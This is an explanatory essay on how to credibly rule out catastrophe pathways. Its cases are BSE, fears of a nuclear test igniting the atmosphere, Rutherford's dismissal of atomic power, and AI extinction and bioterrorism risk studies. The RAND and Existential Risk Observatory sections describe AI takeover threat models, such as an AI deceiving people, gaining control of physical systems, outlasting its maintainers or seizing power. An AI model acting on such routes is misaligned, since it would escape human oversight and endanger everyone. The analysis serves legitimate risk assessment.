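# What it takes to credibly rule out a catastrophe pathway

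## What it means to rule out a catastrophe pathway

Ruling out a catastrophe pathway means showing that one particular route to disaster is impossible, or so unlikely that people can reasonably stop guarding against it. Physicists have made such arguments about particle colliders, health officials about animal diseases, and AI developers about their own models. People use these arguments to help decide where to direct money and attention. Waiting to see what happens is a poor way to check them, because people may discover a mistake only when the catastrophe occurs.

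In November 1986 Britain's agriculture ministry acknowledged the first cases of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle. Cattle were catching it from feed that contained the rendered remains of other animals, and people were eating the cattle. On 16 February 1989 a minister told MPs, "There is no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans", according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. Later that month the government published the findings of an expert working party under Sir Richard Southwood, which thought the risk to humans "remote" (Hansard, 1989). By June 1990 the agriculture minister was claiming "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* contrasts this claim with the private advice the government was getting. NCJDRSU's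 *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK* (2025) puts deaths from variant CJD, the human form of the disease, at 178, including 55 probable cases not confirmed from brain tissue.

The argument for dismissing the risk from BSE was roughly that it looked like scrapie, a disease long present in British sheep. There was no evidence that eating sheep with scrapie harmed anyone, so eating cattle with BSE should be harmless too. This holds only if BSE came from scrapie and, after jumping to a new species, kept the same limits on which animals it could infect. Officials could not be sure of either. Experiments from 1987 already indicated that nobody could predict which animals a strain of scrapie would infect after such a jump. To support the argument, the ministry would have needed feeding experiments in other species, measurements of which cattle tissues carried the infection, and a test for animals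 that were infected but looked healthy. It had none of these when it began offering reassurance. From 1990 onwards, researchers found that BSE could pass through food to domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie, and this cast serious doubt on the second assumption.

### Pathways and the arguments against them

A *pathway* is a described sequence of steps by which a particular actor or process could cause a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides pathways into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, these would be an AI model with dangerous biological capabilities, the release of an agent, and mass injury and death. Chin avoids the more familiar "threat modelling" because it implies an attacker, and some disasters, such as BSE, have none. AI developers often start with the outcome and work backwards.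 One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), begins with a set of catastrophic outcomes and then maps the causal routes that could produce them.

Describing a pathway does not make it likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about AI research, where experiments can show that a particular kind of failure occurs without establishing any probability of extinction. Similarly, if every step in a pathway is necessary, one impossible step rules out that pathway, but other pathways to the same outcome may stay open.

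A *negative argument* is an argument that nobody and nothing can complete a pathway, or that the pathway is too unlikely to matter. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research institute RAND, described a set of them in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

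Some of the team's reasons were *physical bottlenecks*, which are laws of nature or scarce materials said to block a pathway. For example, the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads are too few to irradiate all usable farmland. Other reasons were *capability prerequisites*, which are skills or abilities that the pathway needs and that the actor or AI system is said to lack. The team concluded that an AI system could not finish off humanity unless it could, among other things, keep operating without people to support it. The team also expected communities facing a species-ending pandemic to isolate themselves, so an attacker would still have to reach them. This argument is similar to, but simpler than, *defender advantage*, the claim that protection improves faster than attack and so keeps a pathway closed. A typical example from computing is the claim that software makers will find and fix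 flaws faster than intruders can exploit them.

The hypothesis held only in part. Vermeer's team thought nuclear extinction very unlikely, but judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat and could not dismiss the deliberate release of exceptionally strong greenhouse gases. The nuclear finding covers only the death of every human being. Vermeer still expected a nuclear war on the scale considered to be cataclysmic, so the finding would not justify a government dropping any of its preparations for one.

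To *rule out* a pathway is to show that it falls below a stated level of risk, for stated actors and a stated period. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation do something similar when they write a *safety case*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise, and the argument covers only the conditions it names. How low the stated level of risk should be is a separate and partly political question. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that even a verdict of "impossible" is conditional on the argument being sound.

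To *retire* a pathway is to stop giving it attention and safeguards because someone has ruled it out. Retiring a pathway is a separate decision from the finding that rules it out, and people can do either without the other. British ministers talked about beef as though they had ruled the danger out. Yet by the end of 1989 they had banned the suspect protein from cattle feed, ordered the destruction of visibly sick animals, and kept brains and some other offal out of human food, so the pathway was only half retired. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, officials knew those controls could only reduce exposure, while ministers claimed in public that nothing contaminated was getting through.

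### No evidence of danger, and evidence of no danger

The minister's statement to MPs in February 1989 was accurate but incomplete. A year earlier, a senior official in the same ministry had used almost the same words to colleagues, but had added that "we cannot say there is no risk".

A study can fail to find an effect because it was too small to detect one, as *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a one-page note for doctors, explains. Its main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they were looking for if it existed. They found no difference and declared the treatments equally effective, although their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. Altman and Bland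 advise that when someone reports "no evidence", the first thing to ask is whether there is any information at all. One of their examples, in August 1995, was the transmission of BSE from cows, seven months before the BSE crisis broke.

As a slogan, though, their title goes too far. Cook (2011) objected that it confuses evidence with proof. Nobody has seen a dodo in three centuries, which is excellent evidence that the dodo is extinct. But scientists knew the coelacanth, a fish, only from fossils until a fisherman caught a living one in 1938. The cases differ because people would soon have noticed a large flightless bird on a settled island, but could have missed a fish in deep water.

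A little arithmetic makes this exact. Suppose that one in five old houses on a street has a hidden leak. For any one house the *prior odds* of a leak, meaning the odds before anyone tests it, are 1 to 4. A plumber runs a pressure test that catches nine leaks in ten and gives a false alarm in one sound house out of twenty. The test shows nothing. That result turns up in 10% of leaking houses and in 95% of sound ones. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not, so here it is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. Multiplying the two numbers gives the *posterior odds*, the odds once the evidence is in:

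posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 0.105 ≈ 1/38

The chance of a leak has dropped from 20% to under 3%. Suppose instead the plumber only glances at the ceilings, which reveals one leak in ten, with the same rate of false alarms. If the plumber finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.95, and the chance of a leak falls from 20% to 19%. The plumber can truthfully report no evidence of a leak after either visit.

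The vein trial provided less evidence than the glance. The trial had a 95% chance of producing a "not significant" result if the difference was real, and the same chance, under the usual statistical convention, if the treatments were identical. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the result should not have changed anyone's view of whether the treatments differed.

Beef in 1989 was a similar case. Diseases of this family take years to cause symptoms, and BSE had come to light barely two years before, so doctors would have seen few or no human cases by then whether or not the meat was dangerous. The first three deaths from variant CJD came in 1995. The lack of human cases in 1989 therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, which left the posterior odds almost the same as the prior odds. The reassurance rested on the original guess that BSE was scrapie in a new host.

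Good evidence of no danger is possible, but it requires a search that would probably have found a danger if there were one. For medical treatments, Burton describes such evidence as a large body of results, with many patients and no detectable difference, from which researchers can conclude that any effect is trivially small.

### Two ways to be wrong

Analysts can retire a pathway that is open, or keep guarding one that is closed.

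When people wrongly rule out a catastrophe pathway, they leave it unguarded and tend not to monitor it. Southwood's committee insisted in June 1988 that cattle visibly sick with BSE stay out of the food supply, but the ban on offal from apparently healthy cattle came only in November 1989. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite an estimate that, in the meantime, people ate 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period. The ministry had also declined at first to make BSE a notifiable disease, which farmers and vets would have had to report, partly because an official worried that the public would think meat or milk was dangerous. So the belief that there was little to fear, or the wish to have others believe it, held back reports that might have shown the belief was wrong.

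Wrongly keeping a pathway open also does harm, which people who worry about catastrophes professionally may tend to underestimate. Removing every animal that might have eaten contaminated feed would have meant slaughtering almost the entire British herd, at a cost of something like £12–15 billion. If BSE had been harmless to people, that money would not have made them any safer. Vermeer makes a related argument about AI in Scientific American. He opposes shutting down development to avoid a highly uncertain extinction, because people would lose benefits they care about a great deal. Specialists who spend a year studying a closed pathway also lose that time for studying open ones, and if they keep warning about an impossible catastrophe, officials will be slower to listen to their warnings about possible ones.

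Taking needless precautions and wrongly dismissing a threat rarely do equal harm, and there are usually options between full precaution and none. Compensating farmers for the visibly sick cattle of 1987 and early 1988 would have cost about £1.5 million, roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost of slaughtering the herd. It would have given far less protection, but a probability of harm much too small to justify the slaughter could easily have justified compensation. The minister rejected the idea in February 1988, asking where the offsetting savings would come from. His ministry was responsible for promoting the food industry as well as protecting the public. Precaution would have hurt farmers and the ministry's budget immediately, while a mistaken dismissal would harm people who had eaten the beef, years later.

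### Why famous failures give no failure rate

People remember BSE because the reassurance failed. Had the scrapie theory been right, hardly anyone would now know that a minister ever gave that answer. Dismissals that turn out to be correct lead to no inquiry and have no victims, so nobody collects them. A list of embarrassing quotations therefore gives the number of failures without the total number of dismissals. Ten notorious failures would discredit the whole practice if there had been twenty dismissals, but would be a very good record if there had been ten thousand.

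Before the outcome of the BSE dispute was known, Altman and Bland listed BSE with four other supposed dangers for which people were reporting an absence of evidence: antimony in cot mattresses as a cause of sudden infant death, violence on television, pesticide residues in drinking water, and electromagnetic fields as a cause of leukaemia. Only BSE went on to ruin a national industry's reputation within the year. Five disputes picked for a short article cannot supply a failure rate either, but they show how different the record looks when someone writes the list in advance.

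A more reliable approach is to choose a whole class of cases before looking at the results. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, asks how likely a plausibly alleged extinction threat is to cause human extinction, which at least supplies a denominator, the number of such threats. But anyone able to make this count must live in a world where none of the threats came true.

Historical cases are more useful for showing how arguments fail than how often they fail. They are useful for this only if the reader doesn't judge the arguments by how things turned out, since a dismissal can be careless but right by luck, or careful but wrong because of something nobody could have found out. We therefore judge every case here by what people knew at the time or could have learned with reasonable effort.

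By that standard, some of the British statements were more defensible than others. The February 1989 answer was true but told MPs very little. "Remote" was a defensible judgement on thin evidence, although Southwood later said that his group had considered a ban on all cattle brains a political "no-goer", so feasibility had limited what it recommended. "Perfectly safe" was indefensible when it was said in June 1990, and would have been even if no one had ever fallen ill. The month before, the government's own advisory committee had told policy-makers that a categorical statement of no risk to humans would not be justified.

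## Writing the claim so that evidence can count against it

When a minister called British beef "perfectly safe", nobody could check the claim before people began to die. A claim such as "fewer than one beef-eater in a million will catch this disease from meat eaten in 1990" might have been just as wrong, but officials would have known what they had to find out, including how much infected tissue people were eating and how much it took to make a person ill.

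"That could never happen" is too vague for evidence to count against it. An analyst has to name the actor, the actor's resources, the harm, the period, the level of risk and the assumptions. Risk managers in older industries settle such matters first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that this step determines which harms get attention and how success or failure will be measured.

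### Rewriting a dismissal

Take the sentence "Terrorists could never start a pandemic with a chatbot's help."

"Terrorists" might mean a lone amateur, an organised group or an embittered laboratory employee. Each faces different obstacles, so the sentence makes several claims at once. AI developers have not settled on one actor either. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), OpenAI's threshold for this kind of danger refers to "novice" actors and Google DeepMind's to "low to medium resourced actors". Both companies could truthfully report that a model falls below their threshold but mean different actors. Suppose our analyst chooses one person working alone, with a science degree but no laboratory experience.

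The analyst next specifies the person's resources, such as $50,000 and any AI model on public sale. "A chatbot" is too vague because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, what a model can do depends partly on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. The analyst therefore includes any tools the person could buy and connect.

The analyst defines "pandemic" as an outbreak that kills at least 1,000 people, so that two people who disagree about the claim can still agree on whether one has happened. The analyst also replaces "never" with the calendar year 2027, because "never" covers technology that nobody has invented yet.

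"Could" is ambiguous. The claim may mean that anyone who tried would fail, or that nobody will succeed, and the second depends on how many people try. If each attempt has one chance in 500 of success and 100 people try in a year, the chance of at least one success is about 18%. The analyst decides to estimate the chance for the whole year and sets the level at 1 in 10,000.

That leaves the assumptions. Here is the finished claim:

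> During 2027, there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that anyone working alone, with a science degree, no laboratory experience, $50,000 and any AI model and tools then on public sale, will cause an outbreak that kills at least 1,000 people. This assumes that models sold in 2027 give no more practical help than those tested in 2026, and that suppliers of biological materials keep screening their customers.

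This version is longer than the original but much easier to challenge with evidence. A trial in which similar people got much further with a model than without one would count against it. So would the release of a much more capable model, because one of the assumptions would then be false. Someone who claims "never" could dismiss both the trial result and the new model.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, makes a claim in nearly this form, though as a warning rather than a reassurance like the example above. It names a lone attacker with a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject, and specifies the harm and the uplift, meaning how much AI would raise that person's chance of completing the task. It estimates that the annual probability of the harm would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The figures come from a six-parameter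 model that splits bioterrorism into stages, so anyone who doubts them can point to the parameter they think is wrong. The model draws on case studies, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews.

### Closing a route and closing every route

Suppose that a pathway has five steps, all of them necessary, and that an attacker has a 30% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is:

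0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24%

If the chance at any step were zero, the product would be zero, so one impossible step is enough to rule out a pathway.

The calculation contains a trap, though. The number for each step has to be the chance of completing it *given that the attacker has completed every earlier step*. People who get through two hard steps are unlikely to be typical of those who started. They probably have more skill, money or patience than the rest, and these will help them later as well. If an attacker who clears the first two steps has a 70% chance at each of the other three, the figure becomes:

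0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 3.1%

That is nearly thirteen times higher, and nobody has changed their mind about how hard the first two steps are.

Ruling out an outcome is harder than ruling out a route, because it means closing every route. Suppose there are twenty independent routes to the same disaster, each with the original 0.24% chance. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is one minus the chance that all twenty fail:

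1 − (1 − 0.0024)²⁰ ≈ 4.7%

Twenty routes that each look negligible can have a combined probability of nearly 5%. If each route has a probability of 3.1%, the combined probability is about 47%. An analyst who looked at only one route and treated its steps as independent would have reported 0.24%.

Real routes are seldom fully independent, and this can help the analyst. If all twenty routes begin with the same two steps, at 30% each, and differ only afterwards, the total probability can't exceed 9%, the chance of getting through both steps, however many such routes there are. If one of the shared steps is impossible, so is the outcome, and the analyst doesn't need a complete list of routes. But the analyst then has to show that every route needs that step, including routes nobody has thought of.

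### The objection to long chains

Some people distrust this kind of multiplication altogether. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided the race into six stages, ending at the convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each. By the following March Trump had survived four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, while prediction market odds were about 75%.

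Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this example in 2016 to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He thought that people who multiply their way to a tiny number tend to make three errors. They forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded, or don't adjust it far enough, because it is hard to imagine how much those successes would have surprised them. They leave out other ways of reaching a stage. They also prefer middling probabilities, because a number like 95% sounds overconfident, so anyone can push the total towards zero by listing more stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so. He advised avoiding the method entirely.

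The error about middling numbers compounds when probabilities are multiplied. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is about 90%, but a cautious analyst who caps each estimate at 90% will arrive at about 35%.

Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long chain of probabilities to estimate the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because one route was far likelier than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter who partly defended Yudkowsky pointed out that Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. Anyone who saw both go well would have to rethink the odds of every later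 step, which is daunting to do properly for some thirty probabilities. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions into stages all the time.

Trump's nomination is also weak evidence against the method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August 2015. It says the mistake was more likely in the later stages, where Silver still gave Trump no better than even odds after four straight wins.

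Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, so the objection can only be to the numbers people put in. Still, someone who wants to dismiss a danger should take the objection seriously, because all three errors make the danger look smaller. Kaufman's revision suggests one remedy. After readers discussed his estimate, he removed the steps he thought were very likely to succeed and cut most of the probability he had set aside for unspecified "other" failures. It also helps to start from the end, by imagining someone who has completed every step but the last and asking what would still stop them.

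People who want to raise an alarm can make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many alternative routes can inflate a probability, just as listing many stages can deflate it. An analyst who never gives a route less than a 1% chance will put the overall probability at 18% or more after listing twenty independent routes, even if all of them are fanciful.

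### How the choice of actor changes the verdict

Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) examines whether biological attacks are more likely to come from the many actors with few resources or the few with a lot. Its model is a chain of steps from intention to release. The model assumes that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, staying low for weak actors, climbing steeply in the middle and levelling off for strong ones. It also assumes that power is distributed according to a power law, with a great many weak actors and very few strong ones.

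The numbers below are invented and much cruder than the model, but they show how it behaves. If every actor tried once, the expected number of successes would be the number of actors multiplied by each actor's chance of passing every step.

| Actor | Number | Chance at each step | Expected successes, five steps | Expected successes, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 100 |
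| Trained insiders | 100 | 50% | 3.1 | 25 |
| States | 10 | 90% | 5.9 | 8.1 |

If an attack takes five steps, ten states are a bigger worry than ten thousand amateurs, because an amateur's low chance of passing each step shrinks quickly when multiplied by itself. With only two steps, the amateurs become the bigger worry. Sandberg and Nelson also found that if an attack occurred, the attacker would probably be powerful, but that weaker actors quickly become the likelier source as the number of steps falls. An analyst could therefore be right to dismiss amateurs today but wrong a few years later, if a new tool or service let amateurs skip steps.

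They also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step limits every actor the most. Suppose an amateur has a 90% chance at each of four steps and a 0.1% chance at the fifth. Help that made the four easier steps certain would raise the overall chance of success only from 0.07% to 0.1%.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, builds a much stronger dismissal on this. Montague argues that finding out how a new organism would spread in the real world is so much harder than the other steps that only a well-resourced actor who intends harm could create a new agent capable of a global catastrophe. The paper wrongly reports that Sandberg and Nelson saw the mass of weak actors as the main danger, but its argument depends instead on the difficulty of this one step. Montague offers a theoretical model because empirical data are missing. The conclusion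 also covers only agents that are both new and able to spread over large areas, so assessing the risk of a smaller attack would need a different argument.

AI also helps some actors more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting, and still struggle with the physical work, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to use the information. States may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, yet a modest improvement could matter more for them. For example, if AI tripled an amateur's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, it would add 0.2 percentage points, while raising a state's chance from 60% to 66% would add six points, despite being only a 10% relative increase. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user because a single average would hide this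 difference.

### RAND's test of an extinction claim

RAND's 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is a good case to study because the team wrote down both its hypothesis and its definition of harm. The hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat, and the team defined harm as the death of every human being. The team asked only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether one would try to.

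This definition of harm is so demanding that almost everyone on Earth could die without the hypothesis being false. Vermeer calculated in Scientific American that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and thought that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes a different kind of verdict on each of the report's three routes. On nuclear weapons, the team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". On pathogens, it could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility". It called the mass production of powerful greenhouse gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental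 in it.

The team also concluded that all three routes share four requirements: an AI system would need to have extinction as its objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human maintainers. If all four are necessary, preventing any one of them would block all three routes. But Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. The list therefore identifies what safeguards could target, but it isn't evidence that those safeguards exist.

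The wording of the hypothesis determined which side benefited from doubt. To reject it, RAND's team had to find a scenario and show conclusively that it would work. The team's verdict on pathogens, "We cannot rule out the possibility," fell short of that, so the hypothesis survived. Had the team started from the opposite hypothesis, that AI is an extinction threat unless someone can close every route, that hypothesis would have survived on the same evidence. Which side should have to prove its case is a policy choice, and the analyst should state it at the start. RAND did at least choose a hypothesis that could fail, and it reported the finding that came closest to refuting it. It reached a clearly negative conclusion only on nuclear weapons, and the qualifier "existing constraints" limits that conclusion to conditions in 2025.

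### How specified claims still go wrong

An analyst can follow all of this advice and still choose too narrow an actor. Insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns, so we can learn little about them from novices who lack that access. But novices are easy to recruit for laboratory trials, so researchers can study them much more readily than rogue insiders or states, and analysts may be tempted to apply the findings to everybody.

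A *missing route* is harder to notice. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list how people might misuse their AI systems. Even a careful list can be incomplete. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI system would keep to three methods. Its main example of a missing route was loss of control, in which an AI system first takes power and can then cause extinction by any means and at any pace. Taking power may require far less killing than causing extinction. The group noted that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population.

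RAND's team pointed to a related gap when it wrote that a capable adversary might use several methods together. Three methods can be combined in four ways, and a method that fails alone might succeed in combination with others.

The Observatory fairly warns that ruling out three routes to an outcome would not rule out the outcome itself. Its objection is weaker as an argument that RAND was wrong about the three routes it studied. One reader complained that the group had moved the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone. The group answered that loss of control makes killing everyone easier. That is a reason to study another route, but a country's surrender is a different harm from the death of its population, and a claim about either needs its own steps and evidence.

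Defenders of a dismissal also change their claims, and a *claim that changes when challenged* can survive any amount of evidence. For example, someone says that AI cannot help amateurs with laboratory work. When a study finds that it can, they say they meant difficult laboratory work, and after the next study they say they meant a whole attack. Each revision may be sensible, but nobody has tested the final version. The British claim about beef instead grew stronger without evidence to justify it. In both cases, the remedy is to date the claim, keep the original wording on file, and treat any new wording as a new, untested claim.

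## Arguments from physics and scarce materials, tested on the nuclear record

RAND's finding on nuclear weapons rested partly on the number of warheads in the world, which is now roughly 12,000 but was about 70,000 in 1986. Governments could build that many again, so anyone who makes the same argument in ten years will need a new count.

The count is an argument from scarcity. Scarcity stops people only until someone finds another source or a substitute, or learns to make do with less, so the argument has to include a date and some idea of how hard people would look if they badly wanted more. An argument that really rests on a law of nature holds permanently, for states and amateurs alike. For example, no amount of money or determination lets an attacker get more energy out of a reaction than the reaction releases.

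The word "really" matters because somebody still has to show by calculation that the law covers the case, and that calculation can be wrong even if the law is right.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy that caused more fusion, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, reported the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did a calculation. In an interview printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe recalled finding the idea "just incredibly unlikely".

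Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller himself set out the fullest version of the argument in a secret Los Alamos report in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first bomb test.

They compared two rates. Fusion adds energy to the hot air. Meanwhile the electrons in that air give off X-rays as they swerve around nuclei, and because air is transparent to X-rays, the energy escapes, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain. The fire can feed itself only if the gains exceed the losses. The three physicists called the ratio between them the safety factor:

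safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

Above 1, the air cools and the fire goes out. They worked out the ratio across a wide range of temperatures.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so where the three were unsure, they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They counted every sufficiently violent collision between two nitrogen nuclei as a fusion. Later measurements suggest this overestimated the number of fusions by at least a factor of two. They assumed every fusion released as much energy as the most energetic of the likely reactions. They left out several effects that would have reduced the energy available to the fire.

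Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The forum post *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* puts the safety factor in the thousands at lower temperatures. At its lowest, above 100 billion degrees, it was 1.6. The physicists called this decline the one "disquieting" feature of their result.

They had two more reasons for confidence. First, fast particles carry fusion energy about 57 metres through air before stopping, so they would escape from a smaller fireball. The Trinity bomb was about a hundred million times too weak to heat a large enough ball of air to the dangerous temperature. Second, electrons in a fireball that large would lose still more energy to the light passing through it, which would widen the safety margin.

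The comparison of gains and losses is a stronger part of the case than the factor of a hundred million, because it doesn't depend on the size of the bomb. The factor describes the bombs of the day, and people later built bigger ones. The largest, which the Soviet Union exploded in 1961, released about 2,500 times as much energy as Trinity. Even if all of that energy had gone into heating the air, the bomb would have fallen short by a factor of several hundred.

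The report ended less firmly than it began. It left a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. It also said plainly that its argument against a burning atmosphere did not cover every disaster a very large bomb might cause, since a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause catastrophic shock and radioactive contamination worldwide.

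Other physicists, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, did the further work in the early 1950s, using a purpose-built accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measured rate was lower than the 1946 report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody had told the physicists directly what the measurement was for, which at least gave them no motive to find a comforting answer.

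In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the fear in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ran the problem on modern computers. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reports that Livermore's scientists assumed nitrogen was five times as reactive as Konopinski's team had assumed, then simulated a 375-megaton bomb. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, found that the oceans could burn if they held twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons. This is more informative than just calling the catastrophe impossible, because it shows how different the world would have to be for that conclusion to fail.

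In July 1945 it was reasonable to dismiss the risk, but the case had less support than the later papers suggest. Bethe's estimate was sound, and Trinity would heat the air to only a few million degrees. But Compton and Oppenheimer had agreed in 1942 that they needed experiments to settle the matter, and the key measurements came years after the test. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions in July had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to draw the contrast.

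### The "three in a million" story

Many people know this episode through a number from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account, in The American Weekly, of a conversation with Compton. According to her article, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued.

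No surviving calculation produces such a figure. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report gives no probability and no basis for deriving one. Bethe insisted in print that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Kent asked him through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe instead suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". The two explanations are hard to reconcile. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he never corrected an article that portrayed him as willing to risk the planet.

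If so, the figure is the risk Compton thought tolerable in wartime, and it is almost no evidence of how large the risk was. It has also changed in retelling, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Bethe may have grown more certain over time. In March 1946, when the public was asking about the idea, he called the concern "very well taken" and thought it needed examining in great detail (Bethe, 1946). In 1991 he called the idea "absolute nonsense".

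### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester about experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit its target could release far more energy than it carried, he said, but "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". Anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces the report of the speech in The Times.

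Rutherford's first statement was correct. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other, and nearly every proton in a beam misses. The machine therefore uses much more energy than the reactions release. His second statement covered every way of transforming atoms, including untried ones. He had good evidence that one method was inefficient, but he knew of no physical law that ruled out the others.

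The argument wrongly assumed that anyone who wanted the energy would have to keep using energy to supply the particles. Neutrons carry no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and found it irritating. While crossing a London street that autumn, he realised that a nucleus which absorbed one neutron and gave off two could start a chain reaction, though he didn't yet know of an element that would do it. Chemists in Berlin discovered uranium fission in December 1938, and a reactor was running in Chicago four years later. Rutherford's audience had also heard a hint of the neutron's importance. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in Nature signed A. F., predicted that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research" a few sentences before it dismissed atomic power as "the merest moonshine".

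The historian John Jenkin argues, in work that Backreaction summarises, that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played the prospect down because he dreaded the weapon that would follow. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise describes Rutherford as fearing that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. Private beliefs are hard to prove, but if Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous wrong forecast did not reflect what he believed. An expert who thinks a danger is real has a motive to call it impossible, and listeners can't detect this from the statement alone. They can only ask for the reasoning and check what it rules out.

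### Uranium and the Soviet bomb

By 1945 a bomb was known to be possible, and American officials were asking how long the Soviet Union would need to build one. Their reassuring answer rested partly on the supply of uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, also led the Combined Development Trust, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes as an effort to control the world uranium market. In December 1945, Groves (1945) reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that the Trust's nations controlled 97% of output "from presently producing countries".

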